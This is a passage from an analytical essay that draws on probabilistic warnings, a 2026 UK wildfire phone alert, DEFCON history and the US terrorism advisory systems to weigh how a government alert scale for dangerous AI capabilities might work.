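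Among students who saw only the advice, raising the threshold from 20 to 30 per cent had no significant effect on trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. At the 20 per cent threshold, telling students the probability raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the average expected cost of a night from $1,050 to $991. Always following the advice would have cost $920. Trust also rose, but the increase was only marginally significant.

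The result comes from students playing for a few dollars, so it may not apply to hospital managers deciding whether to disconnect a ward. But it makes sense, because an instruction to salt with no probability attached looks like a mistake when the night stays warm, while a forecast of a 25 per cent chance of ice does not. A probability also lets people with more to lose act sooner. Ugarov (2023) estimates that replacing yes-or-no tornado warnings with probabilities would reduce deaths. People would probably spend more time sheltering in total, but he expects the cost of that time to fall because they would choose better when to shelter.

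### The British wildfire alert

Britain also debated false alarms in August 2026. At about 7 pm on the 14th, the government began sending an emergency alert to phones across England and Wales. *UK government sends emergency wildfire alert to millions in England and Wales* (Bicer, 2026) reproduces the message, which warned of a "very high risk of wildfires nationally" and told people not to use disposable barbecues, firepits, garden incinerators or fireworks. Phones sounded for about ten seconds, even on silent. *Phones sent emergency alert over wildfires* (Davies, 2026) reports that phones in Wales sounded twice because the English version followed the Welsh one six minutes later.

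James Cleverly, a Conservative MP, accused the government of misusing the emergency alert system by sending a wildfire warning. He argued that if ministers sent alerts for "less urgent things like this", people would get into the habit of ignoring them and would then ignore one that mattered. The government replied that frontline fire and rescue services had asked for the message (LBC, *UK government defends use of emergency alert system after warning of wildfires*). The Mail on Sunday's front page headline was "Burnham BBQ phone alert sparks chaos", a reference to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. In *The BBQ meltdown*, written for a left-wing website, Pickard-Whitehead (2026) thought the right had turned a sensible warning into a culture war.

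The alert was not a false alarm. A fire at Stourbridge in the West Midlands had destroyed 19 homes the day before, and Burnham said that 37 fires were still smouldering. The request was easy to justify under the cost-loss model, because skipping a barbecue is a minor inconvenience that is worth accepting even when the probability of fire is low. The Cabinet Office's *Emergency Alert to be sent to England and Wales* (2026) also announced the deployment of troops to South Wales and an immediate ban on the sale of disposable barbecues.

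Cleverly had a better point about the channel. The government introduced these alerts in 2023 for nearby emergencies that might put the recipient's life in danger. On 14 August it used the same piercing sound to ask people many miles from any fire to take a precaution. If they take the next alert less seriously, someone in the path of a flood could be harmed, and a calculation about barbecues leaves out that harm. Nobody has yet shown that people will respond this way, and the tornado studies only partly support him. A government with alert levels could reduce the risk by keeping the siren for the top level and sending lower alerts by quieter means.

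### Probabilities without a track record

For AI, the weakest part of the calculation is p, the chance that someone suffers the loss. A forecaster who gives a 20 per cent chance of frost can check over hundreds of such forecasts whether frost came about one time in five. Nobody has such a record for a new AI capability. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on the Zero Energy network is a success rate in a test, not an estimate of p, and even test results can be uncertain.

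A middle level makes this ignorance less damaging. In the example it is the cheapest choice when p is between 0.4 and 7 per cent, so officials who cannot agree whether p is 1 or 5 per cent can still agree on what to do. If they could only declare an emergency or do nothing, they would disagree. A middle level does not help with every disagreement. If half of the advisers say 0.1 per cent and half say 20, and the government trusts them equally, the average is about 10 per cent, and declaring an emergency is the cheapest choice in the model. Many officials would refuse to declare one on that basis. They might reasonably take the middle step while they gather evidence, but the model covers a single decision and leaves out the value of what they could learn by waiting.

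The size of the loss is just as hard to settle. If L were 10,000 instead of 1,000, both thresholds would fall to a tenth of their value, and declaring an emergency would be justified at a probability of 0.7 per cent. Two people who agree about every test result can therefore still want different alert levels if one fears human extinction and the other fears a week of disruption in hospitals.

Officials cannot simply publish a percentage, the remedy that worked in the salt experiment. A percentage would help the public only if it had a real basis, and an invented one could lose the government trust that would be hard to win back. Officials could describe the evidence and their doubts in words, although the experiment did not test whether that works as well. They would also have trouble learning from their mistakes. A tornado warning runs for a fixed period, after which forecasters can check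 whether a tornado touched down. An attack using a new AI capability might come a week after the alert or two years later, or never come because hospitals had patched their systems. Unless officials say in advance what they expect and by when, they will not be able to count their false alarms.

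## DEFCON: alert levels for armed forces

A middle alert level is useful only if people act on it, and soldiers act on orders more reliably than road managers or hospitals do. Since 1959 the United States has graded the readiness of its armed forces on five levels, called defense readiness conditions (DEFCONs), which let commanders prepare for war in steps. But other governments watch those steps, and in a crisis they may mistake preparation for the start of an attack.

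### The five conditions

In the 1950s each American command had its own readiness conditions. This could have caused great confusion in an emergency, according to a declassified history by NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American officers, approved a uniform system on 25 August 1959, and it took effect on 1 November. It had five DEFCONs and a higher state called Defense Emergency.

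| Level | State of the forces | Name used in exercises |
|---|---|---|
| DEFCON 5 | Normal readiness | Fade Out |
| DEFCON 4 | Normal readiness with a closer intelligence watch | Double Take |
| DEFCON 3 | Increased readiness | Round House |
| DEFCON 2 | A further increase, one step below the maximum | Fast Pace |
| DEFCON 1 | Maximum readiness | Cocked Pistol |

The numbers fall as readiness rises, which film-makers sometimes get wrong. The exercise names keep anyone from mistaking a drill for an order.

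DEFCON is a scale of military readiness. Popular charts often add a description of the danger, such as "nuclear war imminent" for DEFCON 1, and danger and readiness usually rise together in a crisis, but they can diverge. On 25 October 1962, American analysts spotted short-range Soviet rockets in photographs of Cuba. Washington learned only in 1992 that nuclear warheads for those rockets were already on the island, according to the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis*. The danger was greater than American leaders knew, and DEFCON could not have shown this because it records the state of their own forces.

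DEFCON also has a narrow audience. The Pentagon does not announce DEFCON levels, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1979) limited their alert procedures to people with a strict need to know. Unlike a terrorism alert issued to the general public, a DEFCON level only has to be clear to the officers who follow its checklists.

Those procedures describe a chain of command that runs from the president to the defense secretary and through the Joint Chiefs to the commanders. Censors removed the passage on who may declare an alert, but presidents have not always declared alerts themselves. In May 1960 the defense secretary, Thomas Gates, raised the alert level from 4 to 3 after the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, walked out of a summit over an American spy flight. Smithsonian Magazine counts four worldwide increases, starting with this one, and at least a dozen local ones. Commanders imposed some of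 the local alerts on single units.

Commands can be at different alert levels because they face different dangers and have different jobs. In August 1976, after North Korean soldiers killed two American officers with axes, American forces in South Korea went to DEFCON 3, but bomber crews in Nebraska had no reason to raise their alert level.

Each level triggers orders that officers wrote in advance. The National Security Archive (2019), a research institute in Washington, published a 1964 checklist for one wing of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the country's bombers and long-range missiles. It listed what the wing had to do at each DEFCON, so an officer who received the number knew what it required.

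Some levels also gave forces new permissions. In 1959, the United States and Canada agreed in advance that American fighters under NORAD's control could carry nuclear weapons into Canadian airspace once NORAD's commander declared Air Defense Readiness, the equivalent of DEFCON 1. A second agreement that year required the two governments to consult before raising NORAD's readiness in a period of international tension, and to decide together whether to announce it. A government that wanted an AI alert to restrict a model used in allied countries might need similar agreements.

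### October 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was secretly placing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. American forces, except for the army in Europe, went to DEFCON 3, and air defence fighters dispersed to other airfields. On 24 October the Strategic Air Command moved up to DEFCON 2, while the other forces stayed at their existing alert levels.

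Strategic Air Command put an eighth of its bombers on airborne alert, with an average of 65 in the air within reach of Soviet targets at any time. More than 90% of its weapons systems were ready to launch within an hour, including about 1,479 strike aircraft and 182 missiles.

*Nuclear Threats and Alerts* (Burr and Kimball, 2022) reports that the Soviet Union raised its own nuclear alert levels, though not as far as the United States. Burr and Kimball write that neither leader wanted war and that the risk of an accident or miscalculation pushed both towards a settlement. If so, the alert helped end the crisis partly by making it more frightening.

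Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to remove the missiles. SAC stayed at DEFCON 2 until 15 November.

### October 1973

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. The Soviet Union supplied the Arab side and the United States supplied Israel, and on 22 October the United Nations Security Council called for a ceasefire. The National Security Archive's *Kissinger Gave Green Light for Israeli Offensive Violating 1973 Cease-Fire* (2003) reports that Henry Kissinger, who was secretary of state and national security adviser, had secretly let the Israelis know they could breach the ceasefire. Israeli troops trapped an Egyptian army, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, protested over the hotline to Washington.

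On 24 October Brezhnev wrote to President Nixon that the Soviet Union might send in troops alone if the United States would not act with it. Kissinger called senior officials together that night. Nixon, then deep in the Watergate scandal, took no part (Burr and Kimball write that he was drunk). In the early hours of 25 October Kissinger and the defense secretary, James Schlesinger, put American forces on DEFCON 3. The order covered SAC, air defence, the European Command and the Sixth Fleet in the Mediterranean.

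The alert was meant as a warning to Moscow. According to the National Security Archive, the White House could not keep it secret, and the New York Times was soon explaining to its readers what a DEFCON was. NATO allies complained that they had received no notice.

Historians disagree about what the Americans were responding to. Burr and Kimball call Brezhnev's threat a bluff and the alert an overreaction. The historian Sergey Radchenko used newer Soviet evidence and found that Soviet behaviour in the war was "simply a case of bad crisis management", according to Russia Matters' *Brezhnev and Nixon*. JTA, a Jewish news agency, reported that declassified CIA briefings pointed to a different trigger, a Soviet ship that American intelligence believed was carrying nuclear weapons to Egypt. Nuclear policy expert James Acton, quoted by Bunk, thinks the crisis was probably the most dangerous moment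 in the second half of the Cold War.

Burr and Kimball write that the alert disconcerted the Soviet leaders but that they did not react. The fact that no Soviet troops arrived does not show that the warning worked, because Brezhnev may have been bluffing about sending them. Most forces returned to normal within days, and the Sixth Fleet followed on 17 November.

### Sagan's argument about control

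The political scientist Scott Sagan examined this history in *Nuclear Alerts and Crisis Management* (1985) and argued that alerts produce actions nobody planned and that leaders do not fully control what they have ordered. A president may think of DEFCON 3 as a message to Moscow, but the forces receive it as an instruction to carry out many prepared orders at once, most of which he has probably never read.

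In 1962 General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, went to DEFCON 2 on the Joint Chiefs' instructions. JFK+50 (2015), a history blog, adds that he broadcast an alert message on open radio channels, where the Soviets could have listened in. The blog is a weak source for such a serious claim. If it is right, Power himself decided how visible the alert would be to Moscow, although Washington had set the level.

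A better-established example came on 27 October, when an American U-2 spy plane on a routine flight strayed over Siberia and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. Because of the alert, ground crews had loaded nuclear missiles onto the American fighters that went up from Alaska to bring it home, although nobody in the White House had intended to send nuclear weapons towards Soviet fighters.

Officials knew that something like this could happen. Notes and diaries released by the National Security Archive (2012) show senior Pentagon civilians and their aides working around the clock to keep military operations from accidentally setting off a clash. This supports Sagan's point, since they would hardly have needed to work so hard if the orders had been fully under control.

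An alert can also change how people interpret later evidence. NORAD at one time had three main sources of warning: infrared satellites, ground radar and strategic intelligence. If any two gave positive signs, NORAD could judge with high confidence that an attack was under way. In a crisis the intelligence might already have looked positive, so one faulty sensor could have led to that judgement. A government could make the same mistake with AI if it raised the alert level because of a worrying test and then treated the higher level as a reason to believe the next ambiguous report.

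### The case for alerts

The obvious reply to Sagan is that none of these alerts led to war. An alert gives an enemy less to gain from a surprise attack, because some bombers are already in the air and other forces can launch within an hour. This benefit doesn't depend on the enemy reading a subtle message correctly. An alert also gives leaders an option besides attacking or waiting.

The safety record is ambiguous. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, discusses what Sagan has called the "catch 22 of close calls": a false alarm that ends without a launch may show that the safeguards work or that they nearly failed. Defenders and critics of alerts can therefore cite the same incidents.

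The case that alerts send useful signals is weaker than the case that they increase readiness. In October 1969 Nixon secretly raised the readiness of nuclear forces. The defense secretary promised him, in the Department of Defense's *Test of U. S. Military Readiness* (1969), actions "discernible to the Soviets, but not threatening". Sagan and Suri conclude in *The Madman Nuclear Alert* that Nixon wanted to show Moscow and Hanoi he would do whatever was necessary to end the Vietnam War. At the end of the alert, SAC flew nuclear-armed bombers over northern Alaska for 18 hours at a stretch.

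The Soviets gave no help with Vietnam. Burr and Kimball suggest that Moscow may have found the alert pointless or not credible because there was no crisis under way between the two countries. A foreign government had little chance of working out what Nixon's alert was for. Officials did not tell even the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and State Department historians with full access to the classified record could not establish its purpose, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (2011).

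According to The New York Review of Books, the political scientist Richard Betts concluded that if leaders want military signals to match their political aims, both sides need a thorough education in how alerts work. For an AI alert, this would mean ministers rehearsing the levels and reading the orders behind them before they have to choose one.

### Companies without rehearsed orders

DEFCON works quickly because crews have practised. In Air & Space, a former bomber crewman recalled studying the nuclear war plan with his crew each time he was on alert between 1979 and 1983. AI developers and hospitals have no drills for a government AI alert, because no such alert exists, and they are outside the chain of command. In June, Anthropic had no quick way to carry out Lutnick's order as written.

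Early in the 1973 war, Washington asked commercial airlines to fly military supplies to Israel, and all the major carriers refused. Schlesinger recalled that they saw no reason to risk their own people when the government would not announce a national emergency. The Civil Reserve Air Fleet scheme would have required them to provide aircraft, but Kissinger blocked its use because he wanted to keep American help inconspicuous. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld* contrasts the airlines with the air force, whose generals began planning an airlift on 7 October, before anyone had asked them to. They moved munitions to pick-up points around the country and were ready when the order came.

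The reserve fleet was the sort of prepared arrangement that an alert level could use. It failed to help because a senior official did not want to be seen using it, so the airlines' refusal does not show that governments need an emergency declaration to get anything from private companies. Developers could likewise agree beforehand to restrict a model or lend engineers to hospitals at a given level, provided that ministers were willing to invoke the agreement in public.

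The Pentagon has applied readiness levels to computers. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Information Operations Condition* (1999) set up a structured system for the armed services, commands and defence agencies to respond to attacks on military computers and telecommunications. A commander in those organisations can order a network administrator to act, but no government official can give such orders to most of the companies that an AI alert would have to reach.

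Commanders also have a useful incentive to end military alerts, which use fuel, add maintenance and tire crews. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States went to DEFCON 3 and returned to DEFCON 4 within three days. Renewing the Iran emergency for another year, by contrast, places almost no burden on the president. An AI alert would probably be closer to the Iran emergency, because most of the burden would fall on developers and their customers, so it would need an expiry date more than DEFCON does.

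DEFCON is least helpful as a model for deciding what should trigger an alert. Gates raised the level in 1960 because he thought it "prudent", and in 1973 a handful of officials raised it overnight in response to a letter. Speed and discretion may be necessary when missiles can arrive in half an hour, but officials have time to set the trigger in advance for a test result like Zero Energy.

### How a rival might read an AI alert

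Suppose the United States raised an AI alert after finding that a new model could break into well-defended networks. At the new level, government agencies would get early access to the model, guard the data centres where it runs and cut off foreign users. American officials might regard these steps as safety work, but Chinese officials could reasonably see a government taking control of a powerful weapon and denying it to everyone else. They might respond by hurrying their own models through testing, which would increase the danger the alert was supposed to reduce.

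Nobody has issued such an alert, so this is an inference from the nuclear cases, and the comparison is imperfect. A rival that misread an AI alert would have days or weeks to ask questions, rather than minutes to decide whether to launch its missiles. On the other hand, Soviet analysts could look for bombers on runways and ships at sea, whereas an outsider cannot easily see what an agency is doing with a model inside a data centre. The 1962 and 1973 cases are also reassuring partly because the Soviet Union never matched the American alert level, so they don't show what would happen if two rivals kept raising their alerts in response to each other.

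How rivals interpret an AI alert would depend heavily on the actions attached to each level. Telling hospitals to patch their servers threatens nobody, and a rival might even copy the advice. If the same level also included handing a new model to a military cyber command, the whole alert would look like mobilisation, so a government would do well to keep military measures off the scale. It could also publish the actions for each level and warn rivals before raising the alert. Secrecy is a poor substitute, since the White House could not hide the 1973 alert even though the people carrying it out were under military discipline.

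## The colour-coded Homeland Security Advisory System, 2002 to 2011

The American government announced the Homeland Security Advisory System in March 2002, six months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It rated the risk of terrorism to the whole country on a scale of five colours. DEFCON levels go to officers who have orders to carry out, but only federal agencies had to act on the colours. The system lasted nine years. The national level did not change in the last seven, and a government review in 2009 found that the public was indifferent to the system at best.

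### Five colours without triggers

*Homeland Security Presidential Directive-3* (Bush, 2002) set out the levels and suggested measures for federal agencies to take at each. Agencies also had to develop their own measures, and each level included the measures of the levels below it.

| Colour | Name | Risk of attack | Examples of suggested measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Low | Low | Train staff and check buildings for weak points |
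| Blue | Guarded | General | Test links with command posts and update emergency procedures |
| Yellow | Elevated | Significant | Watch critical sites more closely and coordinate plans with neighbouring areas |
| Orange | High | High | Work with police and the National Guard, consider cancelling public events, limit access to threatened sites |
| Red | Severe | Severe | Put response teams in position, restrict transport, close public buildings |

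The definitions were nearly circular. Orange meant a high risk of attack and yellow a significant one, with no test for telling them apart. Officials made a qualitative judgement based on whether the threat information was credible, corroborated, and specific or imminent, and on how grave the consequences might be. In *Color Bind* (2007), a detailed study of the system, the political scientists Shapiro and Cohen point out that a federal plan from January 2001 had described the kinds of intelligence that would trigger each alert level.

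The advisory system used "risk" to cover both the probability of an attack and its severity. The American Psychological Association objected to this in 2002 and suggested separating the two, so that an alert could describe a low probability of a very severe attack.

At first the attorney general set the level. In February 2003 Bush transferred the power to Tom Ridge, secretary of the new Department of Homeland Security. Ridge consulted the Homeland Security Council, which included the president and the heads of the main security departments. If its members could not agree, the president would decide. The system was voluntary for states, cities and companies. The Congressional Research Service (2004) describes the protective measures as mandatory for federal agencies, but the directive lists measures that agencies "should consider", so they too had a good deal of choice.

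The system gave citizens less guidance. The department's notices told them only to be vigilant and report anything suspicious. During the orange alert of Christmas 2003, officials advised people to go ahead with their holiday trips. Kenneth Allen, who ran the advocacy group Partnership for Public Warning, asked Congress why nobody needed to change their behaviour if the threat was credible and serious.

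The designers meant each colour to trigger specific actions. According to an official Shapiro interviewed, agencies and local governments would have twelve months to work out what they would do at each level. The Council would then choose a level to trigger those actions. But the agencies and cities had more pressing work and never wrote the protocols. In national exercises in 2003 and 2005, participants were still unsure what agencies should do at red.

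### The record

*Homeland Security* (2004), an audit by Congress's General Accounting Office (GAO), gives the dates of the five national orange alerts. After those, the department raised the level only for particular places or industries.

| Dates | Coverage | Level | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–24 September 2002 | Whole country | Orange | First anniversary of the 2001 attacks |
| 7–27 February 2003 | Whole country | Orange | Intelligence about hotels and apartment buildings |
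| 17 March–16 April 2003 | Whole country | Orange | Start of the Iraq war |
| 20–30 May 2003 | Whole country | Orange | Bombings in Riyadh and Casablanca |
| 21 December 2003–9 January 2004 | Whole country | Orange | Intelligence about attacks over the holidays |
| 1 August–10 November 2004 | Financial firms in New York, northern New Jersey and Washington | Orange | Intelligence about named buildings |
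| 7 July–12 August 2005 | Mass transit | Orange | Bombings in London |
| 10–13 August 2006 | Flights from Britain | Red | British police broke up a plot against airliners |
| 10 August 2006–27 April 2011 | Other flights, and from 13 August those from Britain | Orange | The same plot |

The whole country was at orange for a total of 93 days, less than 3 per cent of the time the system was in use. It was at yellow for the rest and never at green or blue. The Department of Homeland Security's web page *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2002), as archived in March 2009, shows the national level at elevated (yellow) and the airline level at high (orange). By then the national level had not changed for five years.

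None of these alerts ended because police had broken up a terrorist cell. Arrests in London followed the August 2004 alert, but Shapiro and Cohen found no evidence that the alert had led to them. That alert was unusually specific. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the department warned about the Prudential building in Newark and the Washington headquarters of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. Some of the intelligence was years old, however, which made people wonder about the warning's timing.

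In September 2003 the department decided to go to orange only on "credible, detailed evidence of an imminent attack on American soil". In 2005 Ridge's successor, Michael Chertoff, raised the level for public transport to orange after the London bombings, even though he said he had no specific, credible information about an imminent attack in the United States. Five weeks later he lowered it because there were no specific threats, although he had reported none when he raised it.

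### What an orange alert cost

GAO sent questionnaires about three of the alerts to 28 federal agencies and 56 states and territories. It received answers from 26 agencies and 43 states and territories.

More than half the agencies said they kept security high whatever the colour, so at orange they mostly added to existing measures, for example with extra patrols. Two agencies closed an entrance to free guards for those patrols. Agencies reported extra costs of about $190 a day to $3.7 million a day. For the two alerts of spring 2003, these costs came to less than 1 per cent of the agencies' homeland security funding for the year. GAO warned that the figures were imprecise and left out indirect costs, such as when one agency moved people away from deterring ordinary crime.

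Nobody has a reliable figure for the cost to cities. In March 2003 the U.S. Conference of Mayors estimated that localities were spending an extra $69.5 million a week, based on replies from 145 of the 1,185 member cities it surveyed. The Conference gave them no guidance on what to count, did not check their answers and published the total before the alert was over. GAO thought the estimate too weak to support general conclusions. It had similar doubts about a think-tank director's figure of $1 billion a week for the whole country, which he calculated by dividing the money Congress appropriated for a wartime security operation by the number of weeks the operation lasted. Claims for federal reimbursement are better documented, but they leave out some costs and not every state had filed one. One state estimated that the March 2003 alert had cost it $3.7 million but could validate only $1.3 million.

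States complained more about information than about money. Fifteen of 40 states had learned of at least one alert from the news media before the department told them, and in May 2003 journalists reported the rise before officials had decided on it. In the December 2003 alert, 15 of 42 states received information about threats to specific sites or events, and only 10 received advice on how to respond to an attack. These numbers were better than those for the two earlier alerts. Agencies and states also described "code-orange alert fatigue", the drain on their security staff when an alert lasted more than a few days. One locality took no extra measures because its emergency staff were too busy answering 911 calls.

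The department learned little about whether the alerts worked. After the December alert, 33 of 40 states said the department had asked what they had done, but only 8 said it had asked whether their measures were effective. An agency that told hospitals to patch their servers during an AI alert could find out more easily whether its alert had worked, by scanning for unpatched machines afterwards.

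### Why people stopped acting

Shapiro and Cohen start from the fact that the federal government cannot order a governor, a mayor or a company to double the guards, so it has to use alerts to convince them that the extra guards are worth the money. These officials and companies face a decision similar to the road manager's in the cost-loss model, but they don't have a forecast, so they have to infer the probability of an attack from the alert itself.

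Let A be an attack and B an alert. Bayes's rule gives the probability of an attack once an alert is in force:

P(A|B) = P(A)P(B|A) / [P(A)P(B|A) + P(not A)P(B|not A)]

The numerator is the chance that an attack is coming and the government warns of it. The denominator adds the chance of a false alarm, so the alert is persuasive only if people think false alarms are rare. A building's owner then has to divide the result by roughly the number of sites the alert covers, since terrorists will probably hit only one of them.

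Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack occurs in 1 month out of 100, and that the government issues an alert before 80 per cent of attacks and in 5 per cent of quiet months. An alert raises the probability of an attack from 1 to about 14 per cent. If people come to believe the government issues alerts in 20 per cent of quiet months, an alert raises their estimate of that probability to only about 4 per cent. The table shows the most an owner should spend on protection that is certain to prevent a $50 million loss.

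| | Alert covers 1,000 sites | Alert names 3 buildings |
|---|---|---|
| People trust the alerts | $7,000 | $2.3 million |
| People distrust the alerts | $1,900 | $650,000 |

A national alert covered far more than 1,000 sites. By July 2006 the department's list of potential targets had 77,069 entries, including a popcorn factory and a petting zoo. With that many sites, even a trusted alert would justify spending only about $90 at each site.

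People also lose trust in the alerts, because each one that passes without an attack or an arrest raises their estimate of how often the government gives false alarms. They can't distinguish an alert that scared attackers off from a false alarm. Officials could announce that an alert had worked, but they have an obvious interest in saying so.

The behaviour of local officials fits this account. Phoenix police worked twelve-hour shifts during the first orange alert but did nothing as drastic for later ones. Utah raised its own level for the first alert, then stayed at yellow for later ones because it had no specific information. In polls from 2003, 73 per cent of Americans could name the current level, but most had no reason to act on it, and only 9 per cent said they had changed their daily routine.

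Shapiro and Cohen prefer restoring trust to naming the buildings, even though naming them matters much more in the invented example. This is because a specific warning can reveal how the government got its intelligence, and owners of the buildings it leaves out may relax just as the attackers look for an easier target. They propose that federal officials, states and companies agree beforehand on a list of measures, such as escorts for hazardous cargo, and on the kind of intelligence that would justify each one. Expensive measures would need stronger evidence. A chemical company asked to double its guards would then know roughly how serious the intelligence was without seeing it, and would be more likely to comply because it considered the procedure fair.

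Shapiro and Cohen would start with the 46 most threatened urban areas and make federal grants conditional on taking part. The plan is sensible, but nobody had tested it, and agencies had already failed once to write their protocols. Shapiro and Cohen also rely a good deal on interviews with anonymous officials, and they do not measure how much protection the alerts produced.

Part of the problem would be milder for AI. The British government could publish the Zero Energy result, whereas a spy agency can seldom publish its sources, so an AI alert need not depend as much on blind trust. An AI system that can break into networks might also attack thousands of them at once, so a hospital could not estimate its own risk by dividing the probability of an attack by the number of hospitals.

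### The charge of political use

In late February 2003, with war in Iraq approaching, the administration lowered the alert level from orange to yellow so that it could return to orange when the war began. This was the first publicised change made for reasons other than the threat. An official told the press that they wanted to avoid red, which would mean closing public facilities and "could create a real panic". The motive was practical rather than electoral, but the change damaged the system's credibility because the colour no longer depended only on the danger.

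In 2004 the alerts drew accusations of electioneering. On 1 August, the day of the alert for financial firms, the Democratic politician Howard Dean said on CNN that Bush played terrorism as a trump card whenever something went badly for him, but added that he suspected some of the threat was real. Forty per cent of Americans polled that week said that rises in the alert level were at least partly political. The Democratic presidential candidate, John Kerry, later promised to abolish the system. The alert for financial firms ended eight days after the election.

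In his 2009 memoir, *The Test of Our Times*, Ridge wrote that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and Attorney General John Ashcroft had pressed him to raise the level on the eve of the 2004 election, and that he refused. Spokesmen for both men rejected the story. Osama bin Laden had released a video days before the vote, so officials had a legitimate reason to discuss an alert. The national level stayed at yellow, so any pressure on Ridge failed.

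Shapiro and Cohen take an earlier remark by Ridge as tacit confirmation of the charge of political pressure. In 2005 he said that some people had been "really aggressive" about raising the level and that his department had replied, "For that?" But Ridge also said that he had sometimes disagreed with the intelligence assessment and had sometimes thought even good intelligence did not justify an alert, which sounds more like a dispute about the threshold than political pressure.

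*The Effects of Government-Issued Terror Warnings on Presidential Approval Ratings* (2004), by the sociologist Robb Willer, examined whether a president gains from alerts. Shapiro and Cohen report his results. Bush's approval in the Gallup poll rose by an average of 3 per cent after increases in the alert level. When Willer allowed for the economy and other events, he found that major terror warnings of all kinds raised it by 2.75 per cent. Approval of Bush's handling of the economy also rose, which is harder to explain as a judgement on his record against terrorism.

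These results suggest that a president had something to gain from an alert, but they can't show why any particular alert was issued, because an honest alert would bring the same benefit. The national level had also gone up only five times by then, too few for statistical controls to reliably rule out other explanations. One of those rises came at the start of the Iraq war, when Bush might well have gained support anyway.

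The evidence for deliberate electioneering is therefore thin. The suspicion was still damaging because the department had published no criteria for the levels, so an official who had raised the level in good faith had no way to prove it.

### Why yellow became permanent

Each national orange alert ended within about a month, but the department never lowered the national level below yellow. The difference was probably due to cost. Under orange, cities paid overtime every day, and their mayors complained. Yellow cost very little, so the department, unlike commanders at a high DEFCON, was under no practical pressure to lower it. An official who lowered it to blue would also have taken the blame for any attack that followed.

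The rules for lowering the alert level did not help. Department officials told GAO that, before lowering it, they considered whether the period of the threat had passed and whether protective measures had worked. Those questions suit a suspected plot to attack at Christmas better than a standing threat from al-Qaeda, which has no set end. Bush had ordered regular reviews of the level but set no expiry date.

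As a result, the two lowest levels went unused nationally, and officials were reluctant to use the highest. New York City had been at orange from the beginning, so when the whole country went to orange in December 2003, the city's police commissioner, Ray Kelly, called its new level "Orange Plus".

A permanent alert can also become an excuse for compulsory measures. In November 2002 the city of Columbus, Georgia, made protesters pass through metal detectors, and it later cited the yellow alert to justify the searches. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in *Bourgeois v. Peters* (2004). It noted that the country had been at yellow for over two and a half years, which was hardly exceptional. It also objected that accepting the argument would let the government weaken constitutional rights just by raising the alert level. Frazier has the same worry about AI emergencies, although the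 courts stopped the searches in Columbus.

An AI scale would probably drift upwards too, because a capability that one model has shown will usually turn up in later models, whereas a terrorist cell can break up. If the level depended only on what models can do, it would almost never fall. If it also depended on defences, officials could lower it once hospitals, for example, had fixed the weaknesses a model could exploit.

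### The 2009 review

The colours had long been a joke by mid-2009. Security Debrief, a homeland security blog, recalls that *Saturday Night Live* had proposed a version with off-white, cream, putty, bone and natural. In July 2009 the department announced a 60-day review by a task force. The Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009) records the meeting called to receive the task force's report.

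The task force thought the system had worked reasonably well for institutions. Shapiro and Cohen also give it some credit for leading federal, state and local planners towards a common vocabulary. But the task force judged that it communicated poorly with the public and, according to Security Debrief, found a "disturbing lack of public confidence". The task force recommended alerts for the particular regions and industries under threat, three levels instead of five, and a dedicated staff. Its members were divided over whether to keep the colours.

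They also proposed dropping green and blue and renaming yellow "guarded", which would become the new normal. This accurately described how officials had used the scale, but it would have lowered only the label, because the measures in force at yellow would have stayed the same.

Narrower alerts would have dealt with one cause of failure, vague information, but they would not have removed the suspicion of political motives or given ordinary people anything to do. The August 2004 alert named individual buildings and still drew the loudest accusations of political motives. Schneier (2009), in *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System*, argues that an alert which spreads vague dread without giving people any action to take is ineffective, and even echoes the terrorists' own tactics. Research in the *American Journal of Public Health* in 2009 found that disabled and mentally ill people, several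 ethnic minorities and non-citizens were more likely than others to overestimate the alert level, and to worry and change their behaviour because of it.

The red alert of August 2006 was different because it came with new rules on hand luggage. Passengers had to follow the rules whether or not they had noticed the colour, so the colour may have added nothing to the instructions. Few of them can have learned of the colour from the newspapers. In the five days from 10 August, only six of the 24 stories containing the words "terror" and "alert" in New York's five main papers mentioned the colour system.

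In January 2011 the homeland security secretary, Janet Napolitano, announced that the department would replace the colours with alerts that described specific threats and had end dates. The national level was still yellow when the colour system ended on 27 April.

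## The National Terrorism Advisory System and the British threat levels

In April 2011 the Department of Homeland Security replaced its colour-coded alerts with the National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS), which has no standing level. Officials issue an alert only when they learn of a credible threat. Britain, by contrast, has had a published threat level in force every day since August 2006, and that level has never dropped to either of the two lowest steps on the scale.

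### Alerts that end on a set date

The Department of Homeland Security's *National Terrorism Advisory System Public Guide* (2011) describes two kinds of alert. An elevated alert warns of a credible threat when officials have no specific information about its timing or place. An imminent alert warns of a credible, specific and impending threat. The homeland security secretary decides whether to issue an alert, and some go only to the police or the threatened industry. Most features of the design addressed a particular fault in the earlier colour code.

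| Feature of the 2011 design | Fault of the colour code |
|---|---|
| No alert without a credible threat | A national level that stayed at yellow for years |
| Two alerts with written definitions | Colours with nearly circular definitions |
| A summary of the threat, with the places or industries affected where known | Warnings to the whole country with no detail |
| Recommended steps for individuals, businesses and governments | Advice to be vigilant and little else |
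| An expiry date | No date or rule that forced officials to lower the level |

The expiry date changed the default, so an NTAS alert ends unless an official extends it. Officials can let an alert lapse without declaring the country safe. A draft of the plan limited elevated alerts to 30 days at a time, according to Law Officer's *U.S. to Use Facebook, Twitter to Issue Terror Alerts*. The published guide sets no maximum but allows the secretary to extend an alert "if new information becomes available or the threat evolves". That test is stricter than the one presidents have applied to the Iran emergency.

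### Years without an alert

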